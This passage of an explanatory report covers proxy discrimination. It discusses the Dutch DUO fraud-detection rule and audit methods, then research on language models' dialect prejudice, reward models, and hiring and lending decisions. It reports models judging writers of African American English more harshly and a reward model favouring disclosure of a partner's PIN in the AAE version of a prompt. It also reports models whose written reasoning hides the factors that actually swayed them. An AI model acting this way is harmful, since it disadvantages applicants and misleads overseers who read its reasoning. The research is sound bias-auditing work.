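| Home visit during the 2009–2012 pilots | Up to 4,000 | One of the offers above, if they come forward |

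The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030.

DUO still selects students at random and has begun asking some of them for a document such as a rental contract. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that the agency is also working on a new risk model but lacks enough clean data to validate it. Most records of the old home visits cover students the old rule had picked, so a model trained on them could learn the same pattern. A state commission has advised the government to stop data-driven profiling and to check people at random or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Random selection may waste more visits on honest students, but DUO probably loses little by it, since two of the old rule's three inputs predicted so little. It also produces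 the unbiased records that a future model would need.

### Searching with outside statistics or without trait data

The Dutch audit shows how an organisation can look for a proxy without learning anyone's origin. It first sorts people by every combination of inputs. DUO's four types of education, five age bands and eight known distance bands make 160 combinations. A statistics office then supplies the number of people from each group in each combination, and the organisation calculates

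share of a group labelled high risk = Σ (share of the group in combination c) × (share of combination c labelled high risk).

Suppose the rule labels all 1,000 vocational students living near home as high risk and none of the 4,000 other students. If 40% of the labeled students and 10% of the others have a non-European background, the rule labels 400 of the 800 students with that background, or 50%. It labels 600 of the remaining 4,200 students, or 14%.

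This calculation assumes that the rule treats everyone in a combination alike. That was almost true of DUO's score, but may not have been true of the staff who reviewed it. To measure the staff's effect, the statistics office needs a list of the people they chose. The method also fails when a model has hundreds of inputs, because most combinations then contain too few people.

When no data on the trait exist, an auditor can look for clusters of people whom the system treats badly. Holstege and colleagues tested such a method on 214,599 students from 2014. It splits the students into two clusters according to their inputs, then repeatedly splits the cluster in which the outcome varies most, as long as both parts stay above a minimum size. The method can find differences that arose by chance, so the researchers held back 20% of the data to test the clusters.

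| Cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: university students, mostly living far from home | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2: mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3: more vocational students, living closer to home | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The method found the first three columns by itself, but the last required the counts from Statistics Netherlands. Without those counts, an auditor would have seen that the rule targeted vocational students living near their parents, which DUO's scoring table already showed. Clustering is likely to be more useful for a model too complicated to read. Even then, someone has to guess which protected group a cluster might represent, and the method can miss a group that is small or spread across several clusters.

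### Predicting the trait and tracing its use

An auditor who knows the trait for at least a sample of people can train a model to predict it from the system's inputs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model's AUC to measure the strength of proxies. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The auditor can then remove the strongest predictors and see how far the AUC falls.

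A system with a low AUC can still be harmful. Predicting a Dutch student's background from only the three clusters above gives an AUC of about 0.65, and most students in cluster 3 did not have a non-European background. DUO's rule doubled the rate of high-risk labels, but an auditor might have found these figures reassuring. A high AUC can also mislead, because the inputs could reveal the trait without the system using them that way.

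Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, look at how a model uses its inputs. They extend the definition of proxy use by Datta and colleagues to models that add up weighted inputs. Their method searches for a part of the sum, P, that has both a strong association with the trait and a large influence on the prediction:

association = (correlation of P with the trait)², influence = variance of P ÷ variance of the prediction.

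Suppose a model has two unrelated inputs with equal variance, and only the first is correlated with the trait, at 0.9. The first input's association is then 0.9² = 0.81. If the first input has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 3, the first input's influence is 1² ÷ (1² + 3²) = 10%. With the weights reversed, its influence is 90%. Predicting the trait from the inputs would give the same AUC in both cases, but the proxy affects the model's output far more in the second.

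The search can also combine parts of several inputs, so it can find a proxy that no single input reveals. However, it requires data on the trait and access to the model's weights, and a correlation can miss a nonlinear relationship. DUO's rule multiplied its inputs, so an auditor would have to adapt the method. Someone must also decide how much association with the trait and influence on the decision is too much.

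### Finding and altering a revealing input

Overall measures such as AUC can miss an input that reveals the trait only for a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes looking for the value or range of an input in which a group is most concentrated. The input counts as a proxy if the group's share there reaches a threshold

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population. B, the Bayes factor, is how many times more likely members of the group are than other people to fall in that range. A fixed threshold of 95% would require B = 19 for a group that makes up half the population but about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so it would rarely protect small groups. With B fixed at 19, the threshold for the smaller group falls to 37%.

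In a simulation with 10,000 records, Sharma created an input that revealed the trait only within a narrow range. At the strongest setting, the group's share in that range was 91%, above the threshold of 83%, but the input's overall correlation with the trait was only 0.02. In a standard US census dataset, the test identified "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female.

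The Bayes factor depends heavily on the choice of B. If the students in cluster 3 were treated as a single range, their Bayes factor would be only about 3. That is close to the lowest level Sharma uses, and a lender's threshold of 19 would miss a pattern as strong as the one in the Dutch clusters. The test also examines one input at a time, so it could miss a proxy made up of several.

Deleting a proxy can make a model less accurate, so Sharma proposes altering it instead. A second model uses each person's other inputs to calculate a correction and adds it to their proxy value. During training, this model learns corrections that reduce the group's highest concentration while staying small. Only this step requires data on the protected trait.

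Sharma tried this on 2018 California census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. People without a high-school diploma were disproportionately from the census group "some other race", so the test flagged education as a proxy at B = 3.

| Version of the education input | Highest concentration of the group | Gain in AUC over deleting the input |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
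| Moderate correction | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Strongest correction | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 14.9% | −0.0004 |

The moderate correction kept about three-quarters of the benefit of including education, and the strongest kept half. Random noise hid the group about as well but made the input useless. Altering the input can also give two people with the same diploma different values because their other details differ. AUC does not measure this difference in treatment, which would be hard to explain to a rejected applicant. The other inputs together may still reveal the trait. Sharma acknowledges that it is unclear whether the method is lawful. He works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

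### Privacy rules and the need for data

Most of these methods need data on the trait for at least some people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes such data hard to obtain for traits such as ethnicity, religion and health. It does not treat age or sex as sensitive, so organisations can test for those more easily.

There is good reason for the restriction, because an agency that holds data on origin may use it to choose suspects. The Dutch tax authorities used nationality as a risk factor for fraud in the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021. But without such data, an agency may not notice that it is choosing suspects by origin anyway.

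The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains an exception that lets suppliers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. When the European Commission proposed the amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, it suggested extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Even the wider exception might not have helped DUO, because Amnesty International considers it unclear whether a simple rule like DUO's counts as an AI system under the Act.

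However, DUO could probably have discovered the problem years earlier without recording any student's origin, because Statistics Netherlands supplied counts going back to 2014 when asked. This works only if a trusted body already has the data. Official registers record where people were born but seldom their religion or sexual orientation, so an agency looking for proxies for those traits might have to rely on a voluntary survey.

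## Dialect as a racial cue for language models

DUO could have deleted any of the three named inputs to its rule, but a language model that reads a cover letter or a tenant's e-mail has no separate input to delete, because the wording itself carries information about the writer. Someone who writes "they be feelin too real" instead of "they feel too real" is probably using African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Not all Black Americans speak AAE and not all its speakers are Black, so the dialect, like a ZIP code, is an imperfect sign of race.

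In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine language models the same reasoning problems in African American English (AAE) and in standard American English, and recorded each model's internal state as it reached its answer. A simple classifier could identify the dialect of the problem from these states at least 99% of the time. The models therefore still encode the dialect when they answer, though their answers need not depend on it.

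### Judging people by their tweets

Sociolinguists have long played recordings of two dialects to listeners and asked them to judge the speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models. They put 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), and a standard English translation of each, into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be". They compared the probabilities that a model gave to each possible next word for the two versions.

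For an adjective x, the comparison comes down to

q(x) = average of log [P(x | AAE text) ÷ P(x | standard text)].

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 1.2% after the AAE version of a tweet and 1.0% after the standard version, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.18. A positive average across tweet pairs means that the model associates the word more with AAE.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with adjectives from studies in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the five that people chose most often for Black Americans in 1933 and 1951.

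When the models also matched speakers to jobs, psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest association with AAE, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases with AAE and 62.1% with standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with standard English.

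No court would convict someone because of a tweet, and a sensible system would decline to answer. The trials show which way dialect shifts a model's verdict when the model has no other evidence. Real evidence might outweigh this effect, or dialect might still change the verdict in close cases.

### Kind words about the group

Hofmann and colleagues got much more favourable responses from the same models when they asked about Black people directly. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most with Black people were all positive, such as "brilliant", while those they associated most with AAE were all negative. An auditor who only asked a model about Black people directly would miss the negative associations with AAE.

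Training with human feedback may be part of the reason. In this training, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to +2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black people, named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
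| Speakers of AAE, race not named | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. Human feedback thus improved the models' statements about the group but not their judgments of its dialect, which widened the gap between the two. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know to remove open racism, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. Larger models processed AAE better and were less prejudiced about the group when it was named, but they were more prejudiced about its dialect.

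### Dialect in reward models

Developers often use human feedback to train a reward model, which scores possible answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. A reward model that misreads AAE could pass the problem on to the language model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. When software translated the prompts and answers into AAE, the models picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored the refusal higher in the standard English version but scored the answer that gave out the number higher in the AAE version.

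All 17 models also scored the standard versions of these answers higher than the AAE translations. But when Mire and colleagues used pairs written by people, mostly the same tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used, nine models significantly preferred AAE, six preferred standard English and two had no clear preference. The translation software may have produced awkward text that deserved a lower score. But the tweets did not answer any question, so they were an odd test for a reward model. Yang found that newer reward models' preferences vary by task and model. The evidence better supports inconsistent treatment of AAE than a uniform penalty.

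Reward models also scored standard English replies to questions in AAE higher, though this test again relied on the software's translations. Some users may want such replies. Mire and colleagues cite an experiment in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A model that switches to standard English when continuing the user's own words is harder to defend. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six models favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room" as a continuation of "But I ain't doing no dishes".

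### Newer models and German dialects

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1 and a small GPT-4 model to rate the paired tweets on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they generally rated AAE lower on good traits and higher on bad ones, though most differences were small to moderate. The gaps usually grew when the models saw both versions together, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half on average.

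Asking a model to rank job applicants is closer to the second set-up. But the two tweets in a pair have the same content, so only their wording can lead a model to rate them differently. Real applicants differ in many other ways, so dialect could have a smaller effect on their ranking.

Prejudice against a dialect does not require a racial difference. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) showed ten models passages in standard German and in one of seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian. They then asked the models to match each writer to one of two options, such as a career stall hiring psychiatrists or one hiring farmworkers. Scores ranged from −1, if a model never made the stereotypical choice, to 1, if it always did. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the questions about education, so it made the stereotypical choice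 more than 95% of the time. Because the models had to choose, a slight but consistent preference would also produce a high score.

Among the models tested in German, larger ones were again more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Naming the dialect instead of showing text written in it usually made the bias worse, and Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models in side-by-side comparisons. Hofmann and colleagues named a race rather than a dialect, so this finding may not contradict theirs, although both later teams present it as a contradiction. A model may have learned not to insult Black people without learning anything similar about people who write in Bavarian.

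Prejudice against AAE has therefore persisted since 2024, although its size depends on the test and some reward models favor AAE. The later studies did not repeat the imaginary trials, so it is unclear whether the gaps found there have shrunk. Models also still serve AAE speakers less well. Yang tested models including GPT-5.5 and found that they solved reasoning problems less accurately in AAE.

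### When cues for the same group disagree

Many audits use one cue, such as a name, to draw conclusions about how a model treats a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of cue affects those conclusions. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, Llama-3.1 and OLMo2. The prompts asked questions whose right answers did not depend on race: whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer's conduct was legal.

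The researchers signalled race with a first name, an explicit label, an earlier chat with a real user of that race, or a translation of the question into AAE. For each question, they measured how far a cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue. They then calculated how closely these shifts matched across questions.

| Comparison | Average correlation of the shifts |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
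| Same race, chats from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, chats and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White versions of the same cue | 0.98 |

The last row suggests that much of the shift was unrelated to race. Telling a model that the user was called Tyrone changed its answers in almost the same way as telling it that the user had a White-associated name. The model received both names and labels in a short note before the question, which may partly explain why their results agreed. The dialect condition instead changed the wording of the question itself, and this difference in format may partly explain the low figure for dialect.

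Which group a model favoured also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, and both differences were statistically significant. A single cue gave a different result from the majority of cues about a third of the time, and dialect did so in six of the nine combinations. An audit that uses only names, as many résumé tests do, could therefore find no bias in a model that treats AAE differently.

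### Race, formality or both

A model that marks down AAE may be responding to race or to writing that looks informal. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race. Llama-3.1 guessed Black for 14.5% of the AAE prompts and GPT-5.2 for 9.7%. OLMo2 never guessed Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of any other model. The wording seems to affect OLMo2's answers even when the model doesn't guess that the user is Black, although a model's stated guess may not reflect everything that affects its answer.

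They also tried to separate race from reading level, which AAE lowered, using the Flesch–Kincaid grade. Its formula is

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.

The researchers compared versions of the same question and estimated the effects of the race they signalled, the race the model guessed and the question's reading grade level. Reading grade level significantly predicted the answer in all nine combinations of model and task, and guessed race did so in seven. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, a guess of Black rather than White was associated with a difference of $1,239, and each grade of reading level with a difference of $254.

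This suggests that both matter, but it is weak evidence about dialect. Only 14,440 of the 14.8 million prompts used AAE, so the estimates probably reflect the other cues. Reading grade is also a poor measure of formality. "I ain't doing no dishes" has a grade of 2.9, while the more formal "I am not doing the dishes" has a grade of 2.5.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated their tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could explain the results for AAE. Bui and colleagues likewise found that German dialects usually produced more bias than standard German with random mistakes. Errors alone therefore don't explain the bias, but the German results also show that models can be biased against a dialect without any racial contrast.

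Comparing Nigerian Pidgin with Nigerian Standard English varies prestige while holding nationality and race constant. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten models 260 sentences in standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, and asked about the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The table shows the average change in log-probability compared with standard American English. An increase of 0.18 makes a word about 20% more likely.

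| | AAE | Nigerian Pidgin | Nigerian Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words, tenant | +0.03 | +0.18 | −0.07 |
| Negative words, neighbour | +0.22 | +0.09 | −0.24 |
| Negative words, roommate | +0.20 | +0.11 | −0.18 |
| Positive words, tenant | −0.22 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Positive words, neighbour | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Positive words, roommate | −0.05 | +0.07 | +0.02 |

The models favoured Nigerian Standard English over the American standard, which simple prejudice against Black or Nigerian speakers cannot explain. Abdullah and Orji say that Nigerian Standard English loses this advantage with neighbours and roommates, but they average positive and negative words together. Their table shows a favourable result in both cases, because negative words became much less likely and positive words hardly changed.

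Prestige cannot be the whole explanation either, because AAE and Pidgin attracted different stereotypes. The probability of "shady" rose most for neighbours who spoke AAE, and that of "foreign" rose most for those who spoke Pidgin. But the effects were small, and in some cases a trivial detail, such as liking red rather than blue, moved the probabilities almost as much as dialect did. In addition, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and may have made the standard ones more formal than the American tweets.

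Formality and prestige probably explain part of the effect, and associations with particular groups explain another part. In the tweet at the start of this section's evidence, for example, the AAE version has "cus" where the translation has "because", but White writers use "cus" too. A cleaner test would compare casual and formal writing within each dialect.

The distinction matters less for disparate impact, because a screening model that penalises AAE only for looking informal could still reject more Black applicants. Formal writing may be a fair requirement for an editor, but it is hard to justify for a warehouse worker.

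An employer could translate every application into standard English before the model reads it. This is like deleting a column from a dataset and has similar limits. Hofmann and colleagues got broadly the same results from unpaired tweets, which differed in topic as well as grammar, and translation would not change the topics. Translation can also change the meaning, and it erases the applicant's voice.

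*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a way to adjust the model instead. The method calculates the average difference between the model's internal states for AAE and standard text, then adds a multiple of that difference at four layers while the model runs. This made models more likely to continue AAE text in AAE, and the improvement was about twice that of the best alternative tested. Models that continue the dialect more faithfully may still produce harsh judgments of people who write in it.

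## Influences that language models leave out of their reasoning in hiring and lending

An employer can read the reasoning a language model writes before its answer to check whether a name, a college or a dialect affected the decision, but this works only if the reasoning mentions whatever changed the decision. Researchers use the term "unverbalized bias" for a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but does not appear as a reason in its chain of thought. The term does not by itself imply unfairness, because a model can also leave out a legitimate reason.

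### Realistic prompts and interview rates

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They varied the names and pronouns on more than 100 real résumés to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Each prompt included one of four warnings against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

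With a short prompt, the warnings seemed to work. In four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the average racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page, as a real employer might. With these details, Mistral Small 24B recommended Black candidates 11.6 points more often than White candidates with the same résumés. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

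Whenever realistic details produced a clear gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's description included passages about diversity, but deleting them made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before each answer mostly removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

An employer could therefore test a model with a bare prompt, find no bias, and use it with a longer prompt that makes it biased. The gaps can be large enough to matter legally. With one of the four warnings, Mistral recommended 44.1% of Black candidates and 29.7% of White candidates, a ratio of 0.67, which is well below the four-fifths threshold. Title VII protects White applicants as well as Black applicants.

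Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' reasoning for words about race or sex, had GPT-4o review it as well, and found no mention of either. They also found none in Claude Sonnet 4's built-in reasoning about 63 résumés for which it changed its decision when the name changed. In one pair, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker had the same military career, but the model reached opposite decisions, each with an explanation that looks reasonable on its own. It recommended interviewing Williams, writing that her core skills were transferable, and rejected Baker, citing his mostly government and military experience and an outdated résumé format.

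### A college in place of a name

Karvonen and Marks also tested college affiliation, a cue that stays on many anonymous résumés. They removed the names and pronouns and added one line about membership in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or had mostly White students (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta.

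All four open-weight models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, by averages of 2.3 to 7.6 points. Karvonen and Marks caution that a college can signal prestige, region or academic focus as well as race, and that they cannot fully separate these. Their best evidence that race matters is that most of the gap disappeared when they edited the models to neutralise an internal representation of race, which they had derived from other texts.

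The reported checks on the models' reasoning cover the tests with names, not those with colleges. This matters for hidden proxies because a model's reasoning might openly cite someone's work for the Morehouse alumni network as a strength without showing that it was standing in for race.

### Searching for influences that nobody listed

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and sex. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that choice with a search that works as follows:

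1. A language model reads 30 varied applications and proposes factors that might sway a decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model checks a sample of the pairs, and the researchers discard the factor if too many differ in other important ways.
3. The tested model decides on both versions, and the researchers count the pairs in which its decision flips.
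4. A statistical test shows whether the flips go mostly in one direction.
5. Another model reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs. If it cites the factor as a reason in more than 30% of them, the researchers drop the factor.

Step 4 uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same decision on both versions. If the factor has no effect, flips should be equally likely in either direction. With b flips one way and c the other, a common form of the test is

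z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c).

Suppose a lender gives a language model two versions of each of 1,000 loan applications, one that mentions fluent Spanish and one that doesn't. The model makes the same decision on both versions of 900 applications. It approves 70 only with the mention and 30 only without it, so the mention raises the approval rate by 4 percentage points. The test statistic is z = (70 − 30) ÷ √(70 + 30) = 4, and chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 6 times in 100,000.

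If the flips had split 60 to 40, z would be 2, and the probability of such a result by chance would be about 4.6%, just under the usual 5% threshold. But testing 100 factors at that threshold would produce about five false alarms on average, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of factors. With 100 factors the threshold becomes 0.05%, which the 70–30 split passes and the 60–40 split fails. They count the effect as unverbalized if the reasoning cites Spanish in 12 of the 100 flipped pairs, but drop the factor if it does so in 35.

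To check the method, the researchers told one model to favour certain applicants and hide it. The method found 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly discarded all 40 biases that they had told the model to state openly.

The check in step 2 removed 42% of the proposed factors, including some likely proxies. For example, to vary the prestige of a school, the second model sometimes replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year community college degree, which also changed the level of education. To make an applicant look older, it added jobs and therefore experience. Discarding such pairs makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but many real proxies, such as employment gaps, also carry other information, so the method is better suited to cues that can be changed in a few words.

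### Effects in seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the search to 1,336 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how many of the seven models had each unverbalized bias and how large the bias was in percentage points.

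| Applicants favoured | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Members of minority religions | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Writers of flawless English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Writers with a formal tone | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |
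| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |

The religion effect comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion rather than a majority one. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The other six models are missing from that row because they cited religion too often to be included, so religion may still have affected their decisions.

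In lending, the effect of English proficiency comes closest to a hidden proxy, because mistakes in English can indicate national origin. Gemma 3 12B refused one application full of grammatical errors, giving a low credit score as the reason, but approved a version with the same score and no errors. Its explanations cited language in only 1% of the decisions that flipped between versions, so a lender who read its refusals would have found ordinary financial reasons.

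Speaking Spanish can be a useful skill, a sign of ethnicity or both. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers also tried French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. This is weak evidence that the models were responding to ethnicity, because each comparison used only 200 résumés and Spanish may be more useful to an American employer than German.

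The unverbalized biases averaged 3.4 percentage points. If a model approves 50% of one group and 46.6% of another, the ratio is 0.93, so the four-fifths rule would not flag the difference. A single search can also miss such effects. In five runs of the loan test on Gemma 3 12B, the search found an effect of sex every time but an effect of ethnicity only twice.

All the effects of sex and race favoured women and minorities, as in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. Models that show these effects could still penalise African American English.

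### What the 30% threshold changes

Under this threshold, a factor can count as unverbalized even if the model cites it in almost a third of the flipped decisions. Small changes to the threshold would affect few factors, since only 8.2% of those checked at this stage had citation rates between 20% and 40%. A threshold of 10% would remove the religion effect, which Claude cited 12.4% of the time, and the Spanish effect, which it cited 11.8% of the time. It would keep Claude's 6-point preference for ethnic minorities in lending, which the model cited only 1.7% of the time.

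The threshold also excludes some of the largest effects. In hiring, flawless English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, but the model cited English proficiency in 79% of its reasoning, so the effect did not count as unverbalized. A model can therefore have few unverbalized biases because it mentions the factors that influence its decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in university admissions because it often commented on applicants' race. For one racial factor, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

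Some of Grok's comments dismissed race as irrelevant, and the model that checks the reasoning sometimes treated the mention of a factor as its use as a reason. The checking model's judgments matched those of human reviewers 84% of the time, and its errors more often led it to discard an unverbalized bias than to report a false one.

The search can also miss a hidden proxy that the model cites openly. If a model rejects applicants with employment gaps and says so, the search would drop the gap as a cited factor, even if nobody realised that it was excluding people with disabilities. Conversely, a model might favour a racial group but justify this by citing an activity common in that group. The researchers acknowledge that their method would count race as uncited there, although an alert reader might spot the connection.

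### Salary estimates that favoured men

The preference for women does not extend to every task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in names, titles such as "Mr.", pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording, but had the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert.

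In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. But the male versions of the résumés also had different adjectives and job phrases, such as "technical lead" instead of "people manager". The researchers therefore tested four of the models on 300 résumés, combining each set of names with each set of wording. The table shows the effects on salary estimates in the ordinary recruiter's role.

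| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% |

An employer who deleted names and pronouns would still leave this wording in. If women describe themselves more often as "empathetic" and men as "decisive", the wording is a proxy for sex. Some of its effect may be legitimate, because a technical lead may do different work from a people manager. The researchers did not ask human readers whether the wording sounded male or female.

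The results for race are harder to interpret. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify which group each of 504 versions was meant to represent. From full profiles, the models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White versions only 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing Black and White versions was therefore closer to comparing a clearly Black applicant with one of unknown race. Differences by race also varied widely between models. When the models played an ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

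### Warnings against bias

The simplest remedy is to tell a model not to discriminate, but Karvonen and Marks found that this fails with realistic prompts. It can also increase bias. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models to admit or reject university applicants whose names suggested their race. They scored how much decisions varied by race among equally qualified applicants, from 0 for no variation to 50. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised its score from 13.5 to 19.6. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it to 23.1. Stressing that race must not influence the decision lowered the score, but only because the model then rejected almost everyone.

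Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used a different standard. They wrote 65 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each model's answers with those it gave when the text left out race and sex. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log-odds. A distance of 1.34 is the difference between a 50% and a 79% chance of "yes".

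| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and sex | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Overall, the instructions reduced the average differences between groups but did not eliminate them. They also moved individual answers further from what the model would have said without knowing the trait, often towards "yes". An audit that compared only group averages would have shown an improvement.

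Even when Keita and colleagues prompted the models to act as a senior expert with ethics or fairness training, all five gave men higher salary estimates than women.

### Editing a model's representation of race

As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, which researchers call its internal states. Karvonen and Marks averaged these states over texts about White people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction that tracks race. They did the same for sex. Their edit then moves every internal state to the midpoint between the groups along each direction:

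v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Here v is the internal state, u is the direction, v · u measures how far along the direction the state lies, and b is the midpoint. If the White average lies at 1 and the Black average at 3, the midpoint is 2, and the edit moves a state at 2.8 or 1.1 to 2. It doesn't change the state in other directions.

The table shows average racial gaps in interview rates with Meta's company description, calculated from the study's results for each of the four warnings. Positive numbers mean higher rates for Black candidates, and negative numbers mean higher rates for White candidates.

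| Model | Names: before | Names: after | Colleges: before | Colleges: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

The edit also works when a candidate's college signals race, even though the researchers derived the directions from texts that signalled race in other ways. For two models it overcorrected slightly, so the college line then favoured White candidates. The edit also lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on a test of general knowledge by 3.7 points and raised the share of candidates it accepted with Meta's description from 53.5% to 67.0%. The other models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points on the test.

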